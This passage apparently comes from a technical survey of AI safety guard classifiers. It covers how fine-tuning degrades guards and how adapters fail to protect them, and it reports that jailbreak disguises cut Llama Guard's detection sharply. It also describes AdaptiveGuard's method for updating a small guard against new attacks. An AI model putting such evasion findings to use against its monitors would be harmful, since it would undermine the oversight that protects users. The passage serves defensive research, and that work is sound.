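Here *h* is the feature vector for a test prompt, *h*₀ is the original model's vector for the same prompt, *U* contains the directions, and *F* gives more weight to the more active directions. The sum covers several layers. With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the 20 prompts after fine-tuning, and WildGuard's attack success rate fell to 3.6%, lower than before.

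Training the guard through adapters did not prevent the damage, because the adapters stayed on. Switching them off would have restored the original guard. An adapter protects old behaviour only if the software can switch it off when that behaviour is needed.

### Updating against new attacks

People keep inventing jailbreaks, so a classifier needs regular updates. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts. Disguising the same prompts with three kinds of jailbreak reduced that to 50%, 20% and 12%.

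Their own guard is a version of GPT-2 with only 137 million weights, which take up less than 0.3 gigabytes. It compares the features of each new prompt with those of its training data. If a prompt is unusually far from both the safe and the unsafe examples, the system treats it as a possible new attack and updates the guard with LoRA. The guard typically needed two updates to reach its best performance against a new kind of jailbreak.

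After these updates, the small guard had a median F1 score of 85% on its original kind of prompt, varying by only 0.4 points along the way. Llama Guard scored 80% after its own updates. The stable score is good evidence that a small guard can learn new attacks without much forgetting. The 5-point difference is harder to interpret because Llama Guard may have started lower.

An unfamiliar prompt may be harmless. A customer might paste in code or write in a language that is rare in the guard's training data. If the guard learns from flagged prompts that no one has checked, it could start blocking such customers.

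The need for frequent updates is probably the best practical argument for separate parameters. With a built-in classifier, each new jailbreak means retraining the weights that generate every answer. The developer then has to retest the model's knowledge, refusals and tone, or risk a gradual change that isn't obvious from any single update. With LoRA-Guard or a guard model, the developer only has to retest the classifier.
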